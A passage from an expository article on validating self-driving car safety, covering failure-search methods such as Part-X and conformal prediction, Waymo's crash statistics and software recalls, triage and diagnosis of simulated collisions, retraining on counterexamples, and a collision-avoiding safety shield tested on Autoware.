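Pedrielli and colleagues designed Part-X to estimate what share of the input space leads to failure, as well as to find failures. It samples some points in a region, calculates their robustness values and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model like the one in Bayesian optimisation, to estimate a range of plausible values for the rest of the region. Part-X then does one of three things:

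- If even the lowest plausible value in the region is above zero, it classifies the region as safe for now.
- If even the highest plausible value is below zero, it classifies the region as failing.
- Otherwise, it can split the region into smaller ones and sample those.

In the braking example, Part-X might start by dividing the rectangle into quarters at a delay of 0.55 s and a deceleration of 6.5 m/s². The two quarters with stronger braking contain no collisions, and with enough samples Part-X would classify them as safe. It would keep splitting the other two, because each contains both collisions and safe stops. Its estimate of the failing share would approach the true 11.6%.

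That figure treats every pair as equally likely, so it isn't a failure probability. Under the normal distributions, only 1 encounter in 1,200 ends in a collision. The method also estimates the probability that any failure exists, but that estimate depends on how well the statistical model fits.

Part-X requires a system that always gives the same output for the same input, which rules out a flaky simulator. The tester also has to describe each run with a fixed list of numbers within set limits. Robustness values may jump from one part of the space to another but must vary continuously within small areas. If a software bug causes a collision only in a very narrow band of speeds and no sample falls in that band, the model may predict safe stops throughout it with high confidence. Pedrielli and colleagues tried the method on standard mathematical test functions and the F-16 model, which are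 much smaller problems than a city street with 200 disturbance variables.

Conformal methods make no such assumption about smoothness. Suppose a tester draws 999 random runs and the lowest robustness value is 0.4 m. If the tester draws one more run in the same way, all 1,000 runs are equally likely to have the lowest value. The chance that the new run's value is below 0.4 m is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, however complicated the system is.

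The rule of three gives a failure probability of up to 3 in 1,000 for the same test. The figures differ because the conformal figure is an average over all sets of runs the tester might have drawn, while the rule of three allows for the possibility that the tester drew an unusually lucky set.

Pedrielli and colleagues describe an earlier method that combines conformal prediction with splitting. It estimates the highest and lowest robustness values in each region, then discards the region, keeps it or divides it further. The guarantee covers only runs drawn from the distribution the tester specified, so a tester who calibrates the method on dry roads gets no guarantee for wet ones. The guarantee also fails if a search algorithm chooses the next run.

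### Waymo's crash record

Driving on public roads provides evidence that doesn't depend on a simulator or a disturbance model. The newest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers is the company's own research. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to the end of January 2025. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

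*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it doesn't need mileage figures. Its results suggest the same conclusion.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, carried out a separate analysis that its researchers have not yet published in a journal. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared the rates per million miles with police records for human drivers:

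| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower. IIHS's president concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Teoh and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to new cities or other companies. About half of Waymo's cars in these crashes were empty, which lowers the rate of injuries.

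The study is good evidence about ordinary crashes but weak evidence about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers on the same kinds of road had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about 1.1 on average over its 50 million miles, and a one-in-three chance of having none. The evidence about cyclists is also weak. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, and the confidence interval runs from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate, so the absence of a significant increase doesn't show that cyclists are as safe around these cars as around human drivers.

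### School buses and construction zones

Waymo recalled its software over two kinds of behaviour while its crash rates stayed low. The crash-rate comparisons were unlikely to reveal either kind, because the school-bus violations caused no collisions and the construction-zone failures happened on freeways, which the comparisons exclude.

In the first recall, cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and needing to get out of the way. Waymo's cars were already designed to avoid blocking such vehicles, but the fault appeared only with the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do.

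Waymo deployed that release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring recorded the first known violation on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company began installing a fix on 5 November after "successful validation". Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had failed. If it had, Waymo's validation of the fix also missed a failure.

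The second recall concerned construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced operational measures to help its cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June and resumed service.

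Eleven more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's report on the filings, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. California then barred Waymo from its freeways.

The two NHTSA filings do not describe the tests that Waymo ran before releasing the faulty software. Waymo may never have simulated the relevant situations, in which case it would need to simulate a wider range of situations. Or it may have simulated them and seen no failure, in which case it would need more runs or a more accurate simulator. For example, if the fault appeared in 1% of encounters with school buses, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no failure in 100 simulated encounters.

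The school-bus filing shows that test results can become outdated when the software changes. Even if cars with the earlier software had passed a school-bus test thousands of times, those passes would not have shown whether the August release would pass.

### Rare and unforeseen situations

Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that fixing each surprise as it appears may not make a car much safer, depending on how the surprises are distributed. The table compares two imaginary cars that meet surprises equally often. Their engineers test each car for 10 million miles and perfectly fix every kind of surprise the first time it occurs.

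| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per million miles | Once per billion miles |
| All surprises before testing | One per 10,000 miles | One per 10,000 miles |
| Share remaining after testing | Less than 0.01% | 99% |

After Car B's engineers fix about 1,000 problems, passengers would hardly notice a difference. Car B's surprises have what statisticians call a heavy tail, meaning that very rare kinds make up most of the total. No list of situations could cover them, because the engineers haven't met most of them yet.

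One of Waymo's November 2026 recalls fits this description well. In May, a car correctly stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Tiền Phong reports that this was the only such collision Waymo identified. The recalls involving school buses and construction zones are much weaker examples, because any list of American driving situations would include both. They are better evidence that testers can miss failures in familiar situations.

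Developers have a good reply for ordinary crashes. A measured crash rate includes crashes from every situation the cars met, foreseen or not, so if the rate is low, a heavy tail of rare situations can't be causing many crashes. A car also doesn't need a special rule for each situation if it can slow down or stop whenever something looks wrong. And a company can keep its cars away from conditions they handle badly. In April 2026, a Waymo car detected deep water on a 40 mph road but slowed down instead of stopping. That same day, the company restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

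Waymo also says that it uses a safety case to decide, before each release, whether a car is safe enough. It treats the crash record as a later check on that process.

These replies are weaker when a car enters a new environment. Years of driving on surface streets gave Waymo little experience of freeway closures. A car must also detect a problem before it can stop in response, and some of the cars in the construction zones did not.

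Engineers can estimate how heavy the tail is by recording every unusual situation that their cars meet, whether or not anything goes wrong. Using a method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, they divide the number of kinds of situation seen exactly once by the total distance to estimate how often a new kind will turn up. After 10 million miles, Car A would have almost no kinds seen only once, while Car B would have about 990, which predicts a new kind roughly every 10,000 miles. The estimate depends on what counts as a new kind, so engineers would have to fix the categories beforehand.

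### Testing with old faults

Companies could measure how much confidence a clean test result deserves by testing old software with known faults. Waymo could give the August 2025 release to testers who don't know what was wrong with it and see whether their usual tests reveal the school-bus problem. If the testers found the faults in each of 20 recalled versions, they would probably miss fewer than 14% of similar faults. If they found only half, a clean result on the next release would deserve much less confidence. Recalled versions tend to have faults common enough to have shown up on the road, so this method would reveal less about Koopman's rarest cases.

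Outsiders would also need better records of what happens after a release. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month and location. If companies also reported it by software version and road type, researchers could compare the failures a company's tests predicted for each release with those that followed. They would also have a separate count for freeways, where a record built on surface streets is of little use.

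## Can a counterexample show what is wrong, and does fixing it help?

Akazaki, Kumazawa and Hasuo (2017) observe in *Causality-Aided Falsification* that engineers need some training to appreciate a proof, but a counterexample easily convinces them that something needs fixing. Engineers still have to work out what to fix. Advocates of search claim that counterexamples help with this too, and that the resulting repairs make robots safer.

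The step-by-step search in the braking example ended with a delay of 0.7 s and a deceleration of 5.5 m/s². The car needed 30.95 m to stop but had only 30 m, so it hit the pedestrian at about 3.2 m/s. Suppose this run came from a full street simulation, on a rainy night with parked cars and a cyclist nearby.

### Checking that the failure is real

Engineers first repeat the run, since simulations can give different results each time. In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) ran the open-source driving system Autoware three times in each of 48 scenarios. In six of them, it collided in some runs but not others.

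They then decide whether the fault lies in the system, the simulator or the requirement. If the simulated tyres grip less than real ones do on wet asphalt, the simulator is wrong. If the car had already stopped and the pedestrian walked into its bumper, the requirement needs an exception. The simulator's collision report also needs checking, because collision detectors in driving simulators can miss collisions, according to *ICSFuzz* (2024). Calculating the gap between the car and the pedestrian from their recorded positions is a quick second check.

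### Avoidable and unavoidable collisions

Engineers also want to discard collisions that no driver could have avoided, but researchers define "avoidable" in different ways. In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) call a collision avoidable if a different configuration of the car's path planner would have prevented it. A program can search for that configuration, so no expert judgment is needed.

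*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds before impact, the car had either 5 m of free space beside it or enough room ahead to stop at 6.5 m/s² with 1.5 m to spare. Tran and colleagues compare the car with a careful human driver, as defined by the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. This driver takes 0.4 s to judge the risk, 0.75 s to start braking and another 0.6 s to reach a deceleration of 7.6 m/s².

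The three definitions disagree about the braking run:

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calò and colleagues | Avoidable, if the planner has a suitable setting | At 14 m/s instead of 15, the car stops 2.4 m short |
| Ghazal and colleagues | Avoidable, just | Two seconds before impact, the car has 17.5 m left and the rule requires 17.1 m |
| Tran and colleagues | Unavoidable | The careful driver needs 36.4 m and hits the pedestrian at 9.9 m/s |

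The second verdict is right, but for the wrong reason. The rule assumes a deceleration of 6.5 m/s², but the road in this run allows only 5.5, so the car could no longer stop in time two seconds before impact. It could have avoided the collision by starting to brake within 0.64 s of the pedestrian appearing. Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are heuristic and don't come from a validated standard.

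The careful-driver standard is a reasonable minimum for approving a car, which is how Tran and colleagues use it. It is a poor filter for debugging because engineers would discard collisions that a careful driver couldn't avoid but their car could with slightly faster software. Tran and colleagues object to the first definition because a collision may come from faulty perception or planning logic that no configuration can correct, so a filter based on configurations could discard some of the most serious faults.

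How useful a set of failures appears also depends on the choice of definition and test conditions. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that an ideal system acting about two seconds before impact could have avoided more than 90% of the generated accidents. Ghazal and colleagues put the share of avoidable accidents at 40% in one set-up and 80% in another, where the car under test chose its speed differently.

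It helps to look for avoidable collisions from the start. Calò and colleagues compared a two-step search, which finds a collision and then looks for a configuration that avoids it, with a combined search that looks for both together. The combined search found more avoidable collisions, and sometimes found them when the two-step search found none. The two-step search can miss them because its first step can pick collisions so severe that no configuration avoids them.

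### Shrinking the run

A simulated street contains many things that may have nothing to do with a collision. A shorter failing run is easier to understand, so Arcaini, Ishikawa and Zhang (2022) developed a method to generate the minimal scenario that produces the same failure.

A simple way to shrink a failing run is to remove or simplify one thing, simulate again and keep the change if the car still fails. An engineer might remove the cyclist, then all but one of the parked cars, then replace the pedestrian's 200 acceleration values with a steady walk. If the car still hits the pedestrian after these changes, but stops in time when either the last parked car or the rain is removed, both belong in the explanation. The parked car hides the pedestrian, and the rain lengthens the stopping distance.

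A program that simplifies a failing run needs a definition of "the same failure". For example, removing the rain might improve the car's braking but also make the cyclist ride faster and pull out in front of the car. A program that checks only for a collision would accept this as a simpler version of the original run, even though the collision has a different cause.

### Grouping failures

A search may return hundreds of failures, but engineers want one example of each fault. Ghazal and colleagues describe each scenario as a set of entries recording where every other vehicle is at each step and how fast it is going, rounded down to the nearest 10 mph. The distance between two scenarios is 1 minus the fraction of their distinct entries that they share. If two scenarios have ten entries each and share eight, they have 12 distinct entries between them, so their distance is 1 − 8/12, or about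 0.33.

By their count, a test run produced failures in about 404 different groups on average. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found up to 12 distinct types of collision in one run on Baidu Apollo. These figures measure different things, and neither is a count of faults, because one fault in the planner can cause collisions from many starting positions, and collisions of the same type can have several causes. In the SafePlanner study of Apollo, researchers traced 520 failures to 15 causes, but they had to study the failures and the code to do so.

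### Describing failures with a rule

A group of counterexamples is more useful if engineers can describe it in a short phrase, such as "late detection on a wet road". Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, search for such descriptions automatically. Their program looks for a signal temporal logic formula such that any disturbances satisfying it make the car fail.

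The program starts with 1,000 random formulas. For each one, it generates sequences of disturbances that satisfy the formula, simulates them and calculates the average of

−p(x) · 1{f(x) ∉ ψ}

A run that meets the requirement ψ scores zero, and a run that fails scores lower when its disturbances are more likely. The program keeps some of the best formulas, swaps parts between others and replaces random parts of the rest. After 30 generations, it returns the formula with the lowest average score.

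Few random sequences would satisfy a strict formula, so the program turns each formula into limits on the disturbances. If the formula is □[1,3] (x ≥ 2), the disturbance x must be at least 2 at every step from 1 to 3. If it is ◇[1,3] (x ≥ 2), the program picks one of those steps at random and requires x to be at least 2 only at that step.

Corso and Kochenderfer tested this on a car turning left across the path of an oncoming vehicle. At each step, the oncoming vehicle could speed up or slow down by a medium or large amount, switch its turn signal on or off, change its mind about turning, or carry on as normal, which it did with a probability of 97.6%. Sequences drawn from the best formulas produced at least ten times as many failures as an importance sampler that chose all seven options equally often, and those failures were much more probable.

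Even if every case a rule describes ends in failure, the rule may describe only some of the failures. In the braking example, every pair with a delay of at least 0.65 s and a deceleration of at most 5.5 m/s² ends in a collision, but these pairs make up only 43% of the colliding pairs. A wider rule, with a delay of at least 0.5 s and a deceleration of at most 6.25 m/s², includes every collision, but 54% of its pairs end in a safe stop. Corso and Kochenderfer's score favours rules of the first kind and has no term for how many failures a rule leaves out. Engineers who fix every failure described by their highest-scoring rule may therefore leave most failures unfixed.

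These formulas also describe the surroundings, not the software. A rule about late detection on wet roads narrows down where to look, but the fault could be in the camera software, the brakes or the choice of speed.

### Separating perception from planning

To find the faulty component, engineers can change one factor at a time and repeat the run. Suppose the normal delay is 0.5 s and the normal deceleration is 7 m/s². Restoring only the normal delay lets the car stop with 2 m to spare, and restoring only the normal deceleration lets it stop with 3.4 m to spare. Either change prevents the collision, so both factors were necessary for it, and engineers can't single out one as the cause from this experiment. They can't control the rain, so they would work on the delay or the car's speed.

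Next, engineers can replace the car's perception with the simulator's exact positions. If the car still hits the pedestrian, perception alone doesn't explain the failure. Suppose detecting the pedestrian took 0.5 s of the delay and everything else took 0.2 s. With perfect perception, the car would stop with about 6.5 m to spare, so the detection delay contributed to the collision. The planner could also be at fault, since slowing to 14 m/s beside parked cars would have prevented the collision too. No real detector is instant, so engineers learn more by repeating the run with the shortest detection delay they could achieve.

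Autoware shows why both the planner and perception need testing. In the TeraSim study, its planner crashed often even with perfect information. Tran and colleagues tested the whole system, and their recordings suggest that perception was at fault. In one run, Autoware was travelling at 35 km/h when an oncoming car made a U-turn in front of it. Autoware predicted 1.7 s before impact that the other car would cut diagonally across the lanes and leave the road, and it corrected the prediction only 0.7 s before impact. At 35 km/h, a car covers 6.8 m in 0.7 s and needs 6.2 m to stop, even if it instantly brakes at 7.6 m/s².

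Autoware also underestimated the size and speed of oncoming cars until they were very close. Tran and colleagues conclude that inaccurate perception "could be a primary factor". They are right to be cautious, because the bad prediction came before the collision in the log, but a good one might not have prevented it. Repeating the runs with the other car's true path in place of the prediction would test this.

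### Relating failures to road features

With thousands of runs, engineers can look for features that the failures share. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) applied instance space analysis to a simulated lane-keeping system. The researchers calculated 200 features for each of 6,122 test roads, half of which had made the car leave its lane. Nineteen features described the road's shape and 181 described how the car drove. The method selects the features that best separate failures from successes and uses them to place every test on a two-dimensional map, where similar tests lie close together.

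The ten features that were kept include the sharpest angle in the road and how much the steering varied. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the car tends to leave its lane when a sharp curve follows a long straight stretch, because it picks up speed and then has to steer abruptly. This diagnosis is useful because engineers can test it by slowing the car before each curve. If the car then stays in its lane, the diagnosis is probably right.

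Road length had the strongest correlation with failure, at −0.71, so tests on shorter roads failed more often. The researchers note that length doesn't directly affect how the car drives. A strong correlation can therefore point engineers towards something that isn't a cause.

They also trained classifiers to predict which tests would fail. The best one used both road and driving features, and 95.8% of the failures it predicted were real. But driving features are available only after the simulation has run, so this classifier can't be used to decide which simulations to skip. For a classifier that used only road features, 91.1% of the predicted failures were real, and it found 86.9% of the actual failures.

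Even that result depends on a test set in which half the roads cause failures. In the full collection of more than 32,000 roads, fewer than 10% do. If the classifier made errors at the same rates there, only about half of its predicted failures would be real. Its predictions would still help in deciding which tests to run first. The researchers warn that a different driving system or simulator may produce different features, and that updating the system requires retraining the classifier.

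### Retraining on failures

If a neural network caused a failure, engineers can add examples of that failure to the network's training data. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*. They generated road images that a car-detection network got wrong, recorded the features of each error in a table, and used the table to produce new training images. The retrained network did better than networks trained with standard ways of adding images.

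Later work applies the idea to planning. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) describes a method that turns recordings of ordinary traffic into collision scenarios of a chosen type. Planners updated on these scenarios collided less often in a range of dangerous situations.

Fewer collisions in generated scenarios are encouraging, but the training aimed for that result. In the braking example, suppose retraining cuts the delay in the failing run from 0.7 to 0.6 s. The car stops 0.55 m short of the pedestrian, so it passes the saved counterexample. But it still hits the pedestrian if the deceleration is 5.3 m/s² instead of 5.5, which engineers would miss if they repeated only the saved run.

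The overall benefit could still be large. With the normal distributions used earlier, cutting the average delay from 0.5 to 0.4 s reduces the collision risk from about 1 in 1,200 encounters to 1 in 13,000. If the car meets such a pedestrian once every 10,000 miles, the change would reduce pedestrian collisions over 100 million miles from about eight to fewer than one.

But the retrained network might also brake hard for a shadow once every 1,000 miles. Over 100 million miles, it would do this 100,000 times, and if one in 10,000 of these stops led to a rear-end crash, the repair would cause ten new crashes. These would probably be less serious than hitting a pedestrian, but engineers would never find them with a test set made only of pedestrians stepping out, so they have to test a repair on ordinary driving as well as on failures.

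### A safety shield for Autoware

Tran and colleagues tested a different kind of repair, which leaves the faulty software unchanged. They added a safety shield, a program that estimates how soon the car would hit each object it has detected and brakes as hard as possible if any estimate is less than two seconds. They tested Autoware with and without the shield in scenarios where oncoming cars make a U-turn or swerve around an obstacle. The careful driver could have avoided a collision in every scenario.

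| Situation | Collisions without shield | Collisions with shield |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn, Autoware in the innermost lane | 0 of 30 | Not tested |
| U-turn, Autoware in the next lane | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Swerve, oncoming car at 10 km/h | 15 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Swerve, oncoming car at 15 km/h | 29 of 36 | 3 of 36 |

Across the situations tested both with and without the shield, collisions fell from 53 in 102 runs to 3. All three remaining collisions were in scenarios where Autoware alone had collided every time, so the shield didn't cause a collision in any scenario that was safe before. This is strong evidence that the shield works on the failures that prompted it. However, some of the collision-free runs were extremely close, including two in which the cars came within 0.02 s of colliding, assuming constant speeds.

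The researchers didn't test the shield in one situation because Autoware was already safe there, but the omission matters. In all 30 runs there, the shortest time to collision was between 0.89 and 1.49 s, below the shield's two-second limit. The shield would probably have braked hard every time, although Autoware didn't need it. The scenarios describe no vehicle behind the car, so they couldn't show whether sudden braking causes rear-end crashes.

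The shield can make up for a bad prediction of where a car is going, but like any monitor that shares the planner's sensors, it can't react to a car those sensors miss. All the tests took place in simulation, so they don't show how often real sensor errors would trigger the brakes.

A system that succeeds in one situation may also fail in another. Tran and colleagues tested six driving systems whose neural networks turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. One, LAV, avoided the swerving car in all 18 runs but hit the turning car in all six runs from the lane next to the innermost one. Engineers who repaired and tested a system using only swerves would miss failures like LAV's collisions with the turning car.

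### Automating the whole process

Some researchers want to use language models to connect these steps. Ghazal and colleagues use one model to write scenarios and a more capable one to redirect it when the search stops making progress. About 91% of the scenarios ended in a collision. But the second model is triggered by how often and how soon the car collides, not by whether the car could have avoided the collision. The system therefore automates the search for failures but leaves most of the triage until afterwards.

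*AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes a loop that also includes diagnosis, but it is an early design with no reported experiments. A language model turns a developer's goal into a scenario, runs it in a simulator and compares the drone's records with what was happening around it. The model then suggests explanations and writes new tests. Based on initial interviews with practitioners, Agrawal and colleagues expect that automating this work could reduce validation effort by 50% to 80%, but they have not measured the saving.

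In one example, a drone searching a forested canyon loses sight of a missing person near dense trees, in gusting wind and with poor satellite positioning. The suggested follow-up tests include stronger gusts, a different path for the person, and poor positioning that starts earlier. These tests would help find more failures, but to explain this one, engineers would also need to remove the trees, the gusts and the positioning problem separately and in combination, which takes only eight tests.

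Agrawal and colleagues raise four concerns about their own design. The records have to keep the same meaning when the software changes, or engineers can't compare runs. The system needs a way to choose the next test and decide when to stop. Researchers should judge the whole process, including how long a diagnosis takes, not just the quality of the generated tests.

Agrawal and colleagues are still concerned that language models may "rationalize multi-causal failures", giving a neat explanation for something that had several causes. A model could attribute the lost target to the gust, and an engineer might believe it because the gust did happen. They want every explanation to cite specific moments in the records, mention alternatives and lead to a test that could prove it wrong. The test is the best protection because a model can cite real evidence for a false explanation, but the explanation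 fails if the drone still loses sight of the person when the gust is removed.

### Testing diagnosis and repair separately

Researchers could test how well counterexamples support diagnosis by planting known faults in a driving system, such as a slower detector, a planner that ignores parked cars or a wrong brake setting. They would give the resulting counterexamples to engineers or diagnostic tools without revealing the faults, and count how often each group identified the planted fault. Some systems should contain two faults that cause a failure only together, because changing one factor at a time gives an ambiguous answer in those cases.

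To test whether training on counterexamples repairs a system, researchers would need to train one copy on them and another on the same amount of extra data from ordinary driving. Without the second copy, they couldn't tell whether the counterexamples helped or whether any extra training would have done as well. They would then test both copies on failures from a different generator, run a new search for counterexamples against each with the same budget, and repeat a sample of the tests with a real vehicle.

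They would also drive both copies through ordinary traffic and count the unnecessary stops, which takes relatively little driving. If one copy brakes for a shadow once every 1,000 miles and the other twice, driving each for 20,000 miles would produce about 20 and 40 stops, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Showing that the repair reduces actual collisions on the road would take far longer.
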